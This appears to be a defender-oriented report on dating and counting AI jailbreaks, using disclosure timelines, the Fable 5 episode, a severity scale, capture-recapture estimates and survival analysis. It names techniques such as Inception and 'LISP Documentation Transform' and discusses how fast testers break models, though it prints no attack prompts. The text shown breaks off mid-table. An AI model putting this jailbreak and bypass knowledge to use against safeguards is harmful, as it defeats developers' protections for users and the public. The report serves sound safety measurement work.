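The date the researcher found the jailbreak gives the tightest limit on first use. It implies a lag of at least 22 days, compared with at least 13 from the forum post and 8 from the report. But the only evidence for that date is usually the researcher's own statement. If the researcher names the account they used, the developer can search its logs for the first successful attempt, though with 30-day retention the records from 6 May will be gone by early June.

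Reproduction is the best evidence of detection, because it means someone at the company has seen the jailbreak work. The acknowledgement of 21 May was an automatic reply, so it is not evidence of what the staff knew. A fix does not prove detection either, since a routine model update may block a jailbreak that nobody at the company has heard of.

Some bounty reports put no bound on the date of a jailbreak's first use. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers free access to a test version with the same model and classifiers as its most advanced public model. A jailbreak that succeeds on the test version would also have worked on the public model, but the developer can exclude that success when dating first use because the researcher is an invited tester. If nobody else has used the jailbreak, first use has not happened yet and there is no lag between first use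 and detection.

A report date also can't rule out earlier use of the jailbreak, because the researcher knows only about their own work. If four people find a jailbreak independently, in random order, and one of them reports it, there is a 75% chance that someone else found it first. Those who don't report it may include people who intend to do harm.

Duplicate reports can help estimate how long a jailbreak was in use before the developer detected it, because the second researcher to report it may have found it first. A developer that closes duplicates without asking when each researcher first succeeded loses that evidence. Overlap between reports can also help estimate how many jailbreaks remain unreported.

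### Gaps in published records

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gives the date each developer was notified. The centre, part of Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible. One of the two jailbreaks, Inception, worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. If X learned of Inception only from the centre, it detected the jailbreak at least 33 days after the first notifications.

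DeepSeek is the only developer with a statement in the record. It replied on 27 March that the issue was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. DeepSeek had therefore recognised the jailbreak within 21 days of the notification, but anyone who collected only the status labels would miss this because the record lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected".

For the other six companies, including Anthropic, the centre had recorded no statement by the time of publication, 50 days after the first notifications. That is a long time, but the companies may still have read the notifications. According to the same note, various unnamed vendors had provided statements and changed their services. The record therefore shows that Inception first worked on or before 6 March on the services it had been tried on by then, but it doesn't establish most of the detection dates.

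Publication can come much later than the report. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "LISP Documentation Transform" Tactic* gives a disclosure date of 19 August 2025 and a publication date of 11 August 2026, 357 days later. It gives no dates for the finding, a reply from Anthropic or a fix. One of the models it lists is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025. Unless 0DIN added that model to the record later, someone had jailbroken it this way within two weeks of its release.

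Delaying publication gives developers time to fix a jailbreak before others copy it, but it also leaves many recent reports out of catalogues of published disclosures. A researcher who counted the published disclosures by month might wrongly conclude that people had stopped finding jailbreaks.

The jailbreak reports a developer receives may be in several places. Anthropic has an ongoing jailbreak bounty on HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, and launched another there for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks, and in one version of its policy Anthropic asks people to report them by email instead. A search for the earliest report has to cover all of these, including submissions that staff closed as out of scope.

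The researchers Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned several developers about a universal jailbreak, and some replied that the report was out of scope, according to Futurism. Such a reply shows that someone received the report, but that person may only sort submissions and may never have passed it to the safety team. Anthropic has since announced a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, which should shorten the gap between submission and recognition.

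### The Fable 5 episode

The best-documented case of a jailbreak report is Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| By 12 June | Amazon researchers find a way past its safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury Secretary |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order barring foreign nationals from the model |
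| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has cut off access for everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access, with a new classifier |

The exact day Anthropic learned of the technique is not public. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon "promptly notified" the company, and in their account this happened before Jassy raised the matter with White House officials on 11 June. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also reports that Amazon went to Anthropic first.

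Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the latest possible detection date. By the evening of 12 June, the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed had prompted the order. It therefore detected the jailbreak between 9 and 12 June, probably by 11 June. The lag on Fable 5 was at most three days, or two if Anthropic detected it by 11 June.

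Amazon's success counts as a use of the jailbreak unless Anthropic invited the test. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) leaves open whether the White House asked for the test or Amazon decided on it alone, but Anthropic did not commission it in either version.

Amazon may not have been the first to jailbreak the model. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also done so. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed a bypass, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. These may have been different jailbreaks, each with its own date of first use.

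Anthropic was unusually well placed to find out whether anyone had used Amazon's technique earlier, because under its 30-day storage rule the logs on 12 June still went back to the model's first day. But Anthropic did not mention searching those logs for earlier uses in either its statement that day or its post of 30 June. It did state that nobody had disclosed to it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but someone who had used the technique quietly would not have reported it.

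A log search might not have settled the question anyway. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If so, a search would also match many programmers checking their own code, perhaps from the first hours after release. Investigators would then have to decide whether getting past the safeguards unintentionally counts as using a jailbreak.

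The episode also shows why time to fix and exposure can differ. The new classifier reached users on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 in that time because the model was offline. Willison (2026), who ran a script to see when the model would stop responding, lost access at 9:59 pm on 12 June. Total exposure was therefore less than four days.

The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, people familiar with the matter said Amazon's report showed access to capabilities that threatened national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos.

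Anthropic tested that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

Anthropic's account is more specific than that of the officials Axios cites, who gave no technical details. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, and it chose to share the report with Moussouris. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this report revealed little new, but they don't show what else the same technique might have unlocked. The detection date doesn't depend on who is right, because a developer can recognise that a jailbreak works and still consider it trivial.

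### What a severity score says about earlier use

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
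- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Reviewers can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Discoverability is the score most relevant to whether a jailbreak was used before it was reported. A jailbreak gets the top score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, or both. A high score is a reason to suspect that other people had the jailbreak before the report arrived, and to search the logs back to the model's release.

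A low score is harder to interpret because of the "and/or". A jailbreak that took an expert six months to find and one that a trusted researcher found in an afternoon could both score zero, as long as the researcher tells nobody else. Attackers are much more likely to have found the second one already. To help estimate when exploitation began, a developer should record how hard the jailbreak was to find separately from who is known to have it.

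The scale also omits discoverability for the least serious jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0, with no record of how easily others could have found it. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but discoverability would help date the first use of minor jailbreaks.

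CNAS proposes a similar axis, called diffusion, which measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. Neither proposal includes the date of the earliest known use. A developer could add that date to its reports and state how far back it searched.

### How soon after release could first use happen?

Expert testers can jailbreak a model within hours. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours on GPT-5.5. On Fable 5, it had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic maintained in a statement on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the institute's was presumably narrower.

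These figures measure time spent attacking, not time since release. The institute's staff are specialists who had developed an automated attack in February called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find. A hobbyist would usually need longer. The four people who beat all eight questions in Anthropic's 2025 challenge spent about 50 hours on average.

Testers also fail. CNAS cites a result from January 2026 in which more than 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's defences produced no universal jailbreak. If testers succeed at a constant rate, this puts the rate below about one success per 570 hours, at 95% confidence. The public can put in far more hours than a test team. If *n* people each attack a new model for *h* hours a day and succeed at a rate of μ per hour, the average wait for the first success is

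$$E[\text{days to first success}] = \frac{1}{n\,h\,\mu}$$

With 100 people working eight hours a day and succeeding at the highest rate consistent with the test, the first success would come in less than a day, on average. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about a week. A clean result from a test team therefore does not imply months of safety after release, although the true rate could be much lower and most members of the public are less skilled than professional testers. Some attackers don't need to search, because a jailbreak from an older model may still work on the new one.

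Developers often treat the release date as a worst case for first use. For a popular model, these figures make first use within the first few days after release quite plausible. They can't show that anyone succeeded that early, or that the jailbreak in a later report was among the first found.

Expert testing before release can also let a developer detect a jailbreak before anyone exploits it. Anthropic described the institute's Fable 5 jailbreak in the model card, the technical document it publishes with a new model, so it already knew about that jailbreak when the public got access. If an outsider later used the same jailbreak, the developer should record a lag of zero, because a negative number would pull down its average, and should attribute any harm to a slow or incomplete fix.

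## Estimating how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered from overlapping reports

Logs, archives and bug reports help a developer date a jailbreak only after somebody has noticed it. To estimate how many remain unnoticed, the developer can compare the jailbreaks found by different groups, such as monitoring staff and outside researchers. There are probably few others left if the groups keep finding the same ones, and probably many if their lists hardly overlap.

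### Counting fish, then jailbreaks

This method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. In 1896 C.G. Johannes Petersen used it to count plaice, a kind of flatfish. A biologist catches *n*₁ fish, marks them and puts them back. Once they have mixed with the others, the biologist catches *n*₂ fish and finds marks on *m* of them. The marked share of the second catch should roughly match the marked share of all *N* fish in the water:

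$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It tends to be too high when the catches are small, and it gives no answer at all if *m* is zero. Chapman's correction, from 1951, deals with both problems:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), this began with Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

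For jailbreaks, each discovery channel's list is a sample, and a jailbreak family on both lists counts as a recapture. In a hypothetical example, monitoring finds 40 families, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97 families. The developer knows of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 39 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. One standard 95% interval runs from 75 to 157 families, or 17 to 99 undiscovered ones. The interval is wider when the reports overlap less. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* compared three sources of patient data and attributes its wide interval to how few names they had in common.

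### From a number to a length of time

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, connects the count to time. If 20 people an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, there will be about ten people inside on average. In general,

$$L = \lambda W$$

where *L* is the average number present, λ the rate at which they arrive, and *W* the average time they stay. If five new families come into use each week and 39 are hidden at any time, the mean stay is 39/5, or about eight weeks. With 17 to 99 hidden families, it would be between about 3.5 and 20 weeks.

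The formula allows the time jailbreaks go undetected to vary in any way, but it requires a steady system, and a newly released model isn't one. Old jailbreaks may already work on it, so the number of undetected jailbreaks can start high instead of building up at five a week. Three weeks after release, the formula could therefore give an average of eight weeks, even though no jailbreak can have been in use on that model for more than three.

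The arrival rate is also hard to observe, because the developer sees only detections, not first uses. In a steady system, arrivals equal departures, but some families depart undetected because a model update may break the jailbreak or its users may lose interest. If the developer detects three families a week and two more disappear unnoticed, dividing 39 by three gives a mean stay of 13 weeks, but the true figure is about eight because five families depart each week.

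For the same reason, the mean stay can differ from the mean discovery lag. Suppose that of every five new families, the developer detects four after four weeks each, and a model update ends the fifth after 23 weeks. The hidden stock is then 4 × 4 + 1 × 23 = 39 families, as before, and the mean stay is still about eight weeks, but the mean lag among detected jailbreaks is only four weeks. The developer would never learn about the long-lived families, which make up 23 of the 39 hidden at any moment.

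### Do the assumptions hold for jailbreaks?

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared two medical databases, lists the conditions for using the method with two sources. Four of them cause most of the problems when the method is applied to jailbreaks: the channels must be independent, the population must be closed (nothing enters or leaves during the count), every family must be equally easy to find, and the staff must match the lists correctly. The table shows what can happen to the invented example, with 97 families in every row.

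| What happens | Monitoring finds | Outsiders find | Recorded on both lists | Estimated hidden | Actually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 40 | 30 | 12 | 39 | 39 |
| Both channels copy eight families from the same forum posts | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47 |
| The developer fixes six families before outsiders reach them | 40 | 24 | 6 | 87 | 39 |
| Staff miss four true matches | 40 | 30 | 8 | 78 | 39 |
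| Staff make four false matches | 40 | 30 | 16 | 20 | 39 |

**Independence.** Of the cases in the table, shared forum posts distort the estimate most. The eight copied families replace eight that each channel would otherwise have found on its own, so the lists stay the same length but overlap more. The extra overlap makes it look as if the two channels have found nearly everything. Little's law would then give a mean stay of about two weeks instead of nine.

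Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, describe the same problem in counts of drug users, where the police may refer someone they arrest to a treatment centre. That person then appears on both lists, but the second appearance gives no information about how many people are on neither. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some fish from the first net and adding them to the second. They simulated a population of 200,000 with such referrals, and a model that assumed the lists were independent estimated the population at about 154,400. Its interval, 153,700 to 155,100, was too narrow to reflect the error.

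Referrals happen inside AI companies too. When a bounty report arrives, staff may build a detector for that jailbreak, so monitoring flags it only because of the report. Monitoring may also flag the researcher's own test prompts shortly before the researcher reports the jailbreak. A developer should therefore record how each jailbreak family was detected through each channel, and count a family as a match only if each channel would have found it without the other.

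Two channels that pass nothing between them can also be dependent if they fail at the same time. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on logs of AI agents' actions, with the true count known from a separate ledger. The relays carrying two of the logs went down together, so both logs lost records from the same period. Estimates from those two logs alone were too low by an average of 54 actions, out of 316 to 353, and their 95% intervals contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs.

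The results were much better when Theodoro added a record, independent of the relays, of what the agents had changed by the end of the run. The interval then contained the true value in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs excluded for technical faults all count as misses. For a developer, two classifiers trained on similar data are probably a poor pair of channels, since they will tend to miss the same jailbreaks. A classifier and prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines would be a better pair.

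The method assumes a **closed population**, but fixing a jailbreak removes it before the second sample. In the third row of the table, outsiders would have found six more of the families that monitoring had caught if the developer had not already blocked them. The smaller overlap makes the number of undiscovered families look more than twice as large as it is.

Software teams can avoid this by leaving flaws in place during the count. In *Vulnerability Forecasting*, Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) describe a proposal by the security writer Dan Geer in which one team reviews the code, nobody fixes what it finds, and a second team then reviews the same code. They warn that the result may not be very useful if developers are changing the code quickly. An AI developer should not leave a dangerous jailbreak working on a public model to get this estimate, but it could keep an unpatched copy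 for invited testers and have two separate teams attack it. That would estimate how many jailbreaks testers can find, whether or not anyone is using them.

The difference matters because monitoring can find only jailbreaks that people use, while a researcher can find one that nobody else has tried. Suppose nobody else had tried ten of the outsiders' 30 families. Monitoring could not have found them, so they don't belong in the calculation. Without them, the lists have 40 and 20 families with 12 in common, and the estimated number of undiscovered families falls from 39 to about 17.

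**Equal chances of discovery.** Some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 families, and each channel has a 60% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each channel finds 40 families, and 20 are on both lists. Chapman's formula then estimates that 19 families remain hidden, but the actual number is 40, and 32 of those are hard to find. The overlap comes mostly from easy jailbreaks, so it is a poor guide to the jailbreaks likely to stay hidden longest.

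Specialisation instead makes the estimate too high. If monitoring is good at finding one kind of jailbreak and outsiders are good at finding another, the lists overlap less than they would by chance. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found signs of this in the browsers Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Internal teams and outside bug hunters reported significantly different types of flaw. When both effects are present, they may not cancel out.

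**Correct matching.** The matching rule used to date a jailbreak also determines how much two lists overlap. In the last two rows of the table, an error of four matches is enough to double or halve the estimated number of undiscovered jailbreaks. Theodoro compared two ways of matching log entries in two test environments. With exact identifiers, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time in both environments. With matching by what the action did, this fell to 89% in one and 40% in the other. Jailbreaks have no identifiers, so matching them is more like matching by action.

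### A lower bound, and more than two lists

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to allow for unequal chances of discovery. It needs only the number of families that exactly one person has found, *f*₁, and the number that exactly two have found, *f*₂. Suppose many bug hunters work independently and together find family *i* an average of θᵢ times. If the finds follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random independent events, the expected numbers of families found zero, one and two times are

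$$f_0 = \sum_i e^{-\theta_i}, \qquad f_1 = \sum_i \theta_i e^{-\theta_i}, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2 e^{-\theta_i}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives *f*₁² ≤ *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, so

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

If exactly one hunter found each of 36 jailbreak families and exactly two hunters found each of another 12, an estimated 36²/(2 × 12) = 54 families remain undiscovered, subject to sampling error. This estimate assumes that every family is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, the true number is higher.

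Hunters who copy from one another usually lower the bound, which leaves it valid but less useful. Fixes and missed matches are worse, because they reduce *f*₂ and can push the bound above the true number. The bound also gives almost no information about a jailbreak that only its inventor could find, because such a family adds one to *f*₀ and practically nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂.

A developer with three lists can try to measure the dependence between them. Each known family is on all three lists, exactly two, or only one, which gives seven possible combinations. The developer fits a log-linear model to the seven counts to predict the eighth, the number of families on no list. The model can allow for a link between any two lists, but the developer has to assume something about how all three interact, usually that the link between two lists is the same whether or not a family is on the third.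 Jones and colleagues quote another statistician who called this assumption an "act of faith".

The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of model. Lists of people in drug treatment, arrested for possession or on probation in England contained 192,551 problem drug users. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules would select the model with the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. The estimated number of hidden users varied almost eightfold. If these had been undiscovered jailbreaks, the estimated mean time before discovery would have varied just as much.

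Estimates that use extra lists can also be wrong without any warning. Theodoro ran simulations with three logs in which records went missing slightly more often for actions that one of the logs could not capture. When the loss rate for those actions was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. A developer should calculate the number of undiscovered jailbreaks under several plausible models and publish the whole range.

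### How often people rediscover software flaws

No developer appears to have published how often two people independently report the same jailbreak, but software companies have kept similar records for vulnerabilities for years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had disclosed.

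| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Disclosed more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Earlier estimates ranged from about 1% to 9%, and a RAND study of a small private collection estimated 5.76% a year. Herr and colleagues corrected their first version, published in July 2017, because it relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

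Atefi and colleagues used a larger set of browser records, running to September 2022. In Chromium, 8.63% of the flaws in stable releases, the versions most people use, were also reported by a second person, as were 4.26% of those in development releases. In Firefox, the rates were 9.27% for stable releases and 12.37% for development releases.

These rates depend on how many people are looking and for how long. Chromium's stable releases had 1,297 outside reporters, while its development releases had 198. Flaws in stable releases also took an average of 81 days to fix, compared with 12 days in development releases, which left more time for a second report. After accounting for these differences, Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are probably harder to find, even though they look easier to find in Chromium's figures. Similarly, a developer that fixes jailbreaks in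 ten days will get fewer duplicates than one that takes two months, even if their jailbreaks are equally easy to find.

All these rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw after a fix is public, and criminals have little reason to report one at all. Some rediscoveries also go unrecorded. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the OpenSSL row.

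This makes it risky to put bounty data straight into a capture-recapture formula. In the Chrome data, 1,603 flaws were each disclosed by only one party, and about 156 by exactly two. Chao's formula would imply that at least 8,200 other serious flaws had gone unreported. But Google was fixing flaws throughout those years, and each fix prevented later duplicate reports, so this minimum could be far too high.

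The gaps between reports may be more useful for estimating lags. For both Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, and the average gap for Android was just under a month and a half. If the person who reports a jailbreak is its second finder, these gaps suggest how long the first finder might have had it. But they will underestimate how long attackers have a jailbreak, because a second report is unlikely after a fix.

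### Is the number of undiscovered jailbreaks unlimited?

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that there is no useful answer to how many vulnerabilities remain in software, because there will always be more. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. From these results, Spring concludes that no general method can list all the vulnerabilities in a program.

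A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. But Spring calculates that a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, and cryptographers already consider a search through 10⁷⁷ possibilities out of reach. Methods that check many states at once help, but not nearly enough to make a full check feasible.

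Spring also rejects fish-counting for fuzzing, a way of finding flaws by feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. His reasons are that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and that separate runs are not statistically independent. Both objections apply to jailbreaks, and there are also far too many possible prompts to try them all.

However, a search too large to finish could turn up few more flaws or many, so the size of the search does not determine how many there are. More importantly, a jailbreak that nobody has found yet has no discovery lag, so a developer estimating that lag can ignore it, even if there are infinitely many like it. The developer needs to estimate how many jailbreaks attackers have found or are likely to find soon.

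The number of undiscovered jailbreaks may well be limited. Atefi and colleagues found that rediscoveries cluster in the first days after a flaw's first report. They take this as a sign that a small pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Leverett and colleagues could forecast the yearly number of published vulnerabilities a year ahead to within 3% on average, so the rate of discovery can be steady even if the supply of flaws is unlimited. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth to an attacker.

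Capture-recapture estimates are therefore best read as the number of families that people like those who made the lists could find. Attackers may differ from those people. All 37 of the Chromium flaws that Atefi and colleagues identified as exploited affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, the component most often exploited was relatively rare in outsiders' reports. The evidence is thin, with only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, but it is a reason to expect the estimate to miss some of the jailbreaks attackers use.

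### How AI-assisted bug finding changes the overlap

AI tools make it easier to look for flaws, and they could either raise or lower the overlap between lists. If monitoring staff and outsiders search for jailbreaks with the same model, they will tend to find the same ones. Herr and colleagues count it as a genuine rediscovery when two people find a flaw with the same tool, because an attacker could use that tool too. This is sensible for judging whether attackers will find a particular flaw. But for estimating how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, a shared tool has the same effect as a shared forum post, and the estimate may leave out everything the tool can't find.

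Channels that use different tools may overlap very little. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI agents with Snyk's code scanner, using the scanner's findings as the reference. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the reference flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database query, but none of those involving insecure connections. Two such lists would overlap a lot for some types of flaw and not at all for others, so a single estimate for all types could be badly wrong.

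AI also changes which reports arrive. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how bounty platforms received so many poor AI-generated reports that they began to demand working demonstrations, charge deposits and limit submissions. One platform reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. The paper doesn't measure overlap, but it cites an earlier study in which a surge of new researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic produced a disproportionate rise in duplicates. More searchers may therefore mean more overlap, while limits on who can report would remove some of the duplicates that the method needs. A developer can reduce the damage to the estimate by logging every valid duplicate, even if it pays only for the first report, and by recording which tools each finder used.

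Faster discovery by attackers would also make the mean stay calculated from Little's law too short for a while. If AI tools doubled the number of new families from five to ten a week, the hidden stock would still be about 39 at first. The formula would then give a mean stay of four weeks instead of eight, even though the developer had not become quicker at detecting jailbreaks.

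## Estimating typical lags when many dates are only bounded

Overlapping discoveries give, at best, an average time in use. A safety case also needs to show how often a jailbreak goes unnoticed for two months or more, and a developer can estimate that only by pooling the lags of many past jailbreaks. Most of those lags will be inexact, because a jailbreak may have been in use before the logs begin, or the model's release date may be the only limit on when its use began. Medical researchers have the same problem when they don't know when patients were infected, and the methods they use, known as survival analysis, also work for jailbreaks.

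The central quantity is the survival function

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

where *T* is the discovery lag. If *S*(60) = 0.2, a fifth of jailbreaks go undetected for more than 60 days. The hazard is the rate of detection among the jailbreaks that are still undetected:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}$$

where *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a lag of *t* days. A hazard of 0.02 per day means that about 2% of the remaining jailbreaks come to light each day.

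If the hazard is a constant λ, lags follow an exponential distribution with *S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) and a mean of 1/λ. For jailbreaks, the hazard probably falls over time, because developers detect the easy ones early and the hard ones remain. Suppose half of all jailbreaks have an average lag of 10 days and the other half 100 days, with a constant hazard in each half. The combined hazard starts at 5.5% a day and falls towards 1%.

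### Left-censored dates and right-censored lags

The direction of censoring is easy to get backwards because it differs between the date of first use and the lag. If a jailbreak was already in use when the developer's logs begin, its date of first use is left-censored because it falls before the first log entry. An earlier start means a longer lag, so the developer knows only that the lag exceeds some value, which makes the lag right-censored. A lag is left-censored when the developer has only an upper bound, such as the time since the model's release, and interval-censored when the developer has both bounds.

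The table uses the invented case, in which the developer recognised the jailbreak 88 days after the model's release and had 30 days of logs.

| Evidence | Lag | Type | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs, first use on 20 March | 69 days | Exact | *f*(69) |
| Matching prompts from the first day of the logs | Over 30 days | Right-censored | *S*(30) |
| Release date only | At most 88 days | Left-censored | 1 − *S*(88) |
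| Both the logs and the release date | 30 to 88 days | Interval-censored | *S*(30) − *S*(88) |

The last three terms are versions of one formula, which *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) gives for a lag between *L* and *R*:

$$P(L < T \le R) = S(L) - S(R)$$

Setting *R* to infinity gives the right-censored term, and setting *L* to zero gives the left-censored one. The release date always gives some upper bound on the lag, but for an old model that bound is so loose that the lag is effectively right-censored. The developer multiplies the terms for all its jailbreaks to get the likelihood, which measures how well a given survival curve fits the data, and looks for the curve that maximizes it.

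### What five lags can show

Suppose a developer knows that three lags were 3, 10 and 20 days, and knows only that two others exceeded 30 days. Averaging just the three exact lags gives 11 days, which is too low because it leaves out the two longest lags.

An exponential model can use all five. Each exact lag contributes λe^(−λ*t*) and each right-censored one e^(−30λ), so the likelihood is

$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^3 e^{-(3+10+20+30+30)\lambda} = \lambda^3 e^{-93\lambda}$$

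The likelihood is largest at λ = 3/93, which gives a mean of 31 days, nearly three times the first answer. With only three exact lags, the uncertainty is large, and a rough 95% interval for the mean runs from 13 to 150 days.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator doesn't assume a shape for the curve. At each exact lag *t*ᵢ it multiplies the curve by the share of jailbreaks that remained undetected:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \frac{n_i - d_i}{n_i}$$

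Here *d*ᵢ is the number of lags equal to *t*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ the number at least that long. The curve falls to 4/5 at day 3, then to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at day 10, and to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 at day 20. It stays at 0.4 until day 30, after which it can't be determined from the data. The median lag is 20 days, when the curve first reaches 50% or less. The mean can't be estimated because it depends on how far beyond 30 days the last two lags run. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, prefers the median because extreme or heavily censored values affect it less.

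The exponential model's mean depends on an assumption about what happens after day 30. A lognormal model, in which the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, uses a different assumption. Fitting both models to the same five lags gives these results.

| | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median lag | 21 days | 20 days |
| Mean lag | 31 days | 48 days |
| Share over 60 days | 14% | 20% |
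| Share over 240 days | 0.04% | 3% |

The two models' medians agree, but their estimates of the share of jailbreaks that last more than eight months differ by a factor of about 70. The data can't show which model is right, because the likelihood is only 1.2 times as high under the lognormal model. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, recommend fitting several distributions and comparing them. With only five lags, the comparison mainly shows that estimates of the longest lags are very uncertain.

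Real delays can be even more skewed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study of software vulnerabilities in which the median time until someone published exploit code was 2 days and the mean was 91 days.

### Turnbull's estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator requires the number of jailbreaks still undetected at each exact lag. If a jailbreak's lag is known only to be between 30 and 88 days, the developer can't tell whether to count it as detected at a lag of 50 days. Left-censored lags cause the same problem.

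In 1976 Turnbull published a method that accepts any mixture of bounds. Suppose a developer has four jailbreaks, and the last is the invented case.

| Jailbreak | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A | No logs, model released 20 days before detection | 0 to 20 days |
| B | In use for at least 10 days, model released 40 days before detection | 10 to 40 days |
| C | In use from the first day of a 30-day log, old model | Over 30 days |
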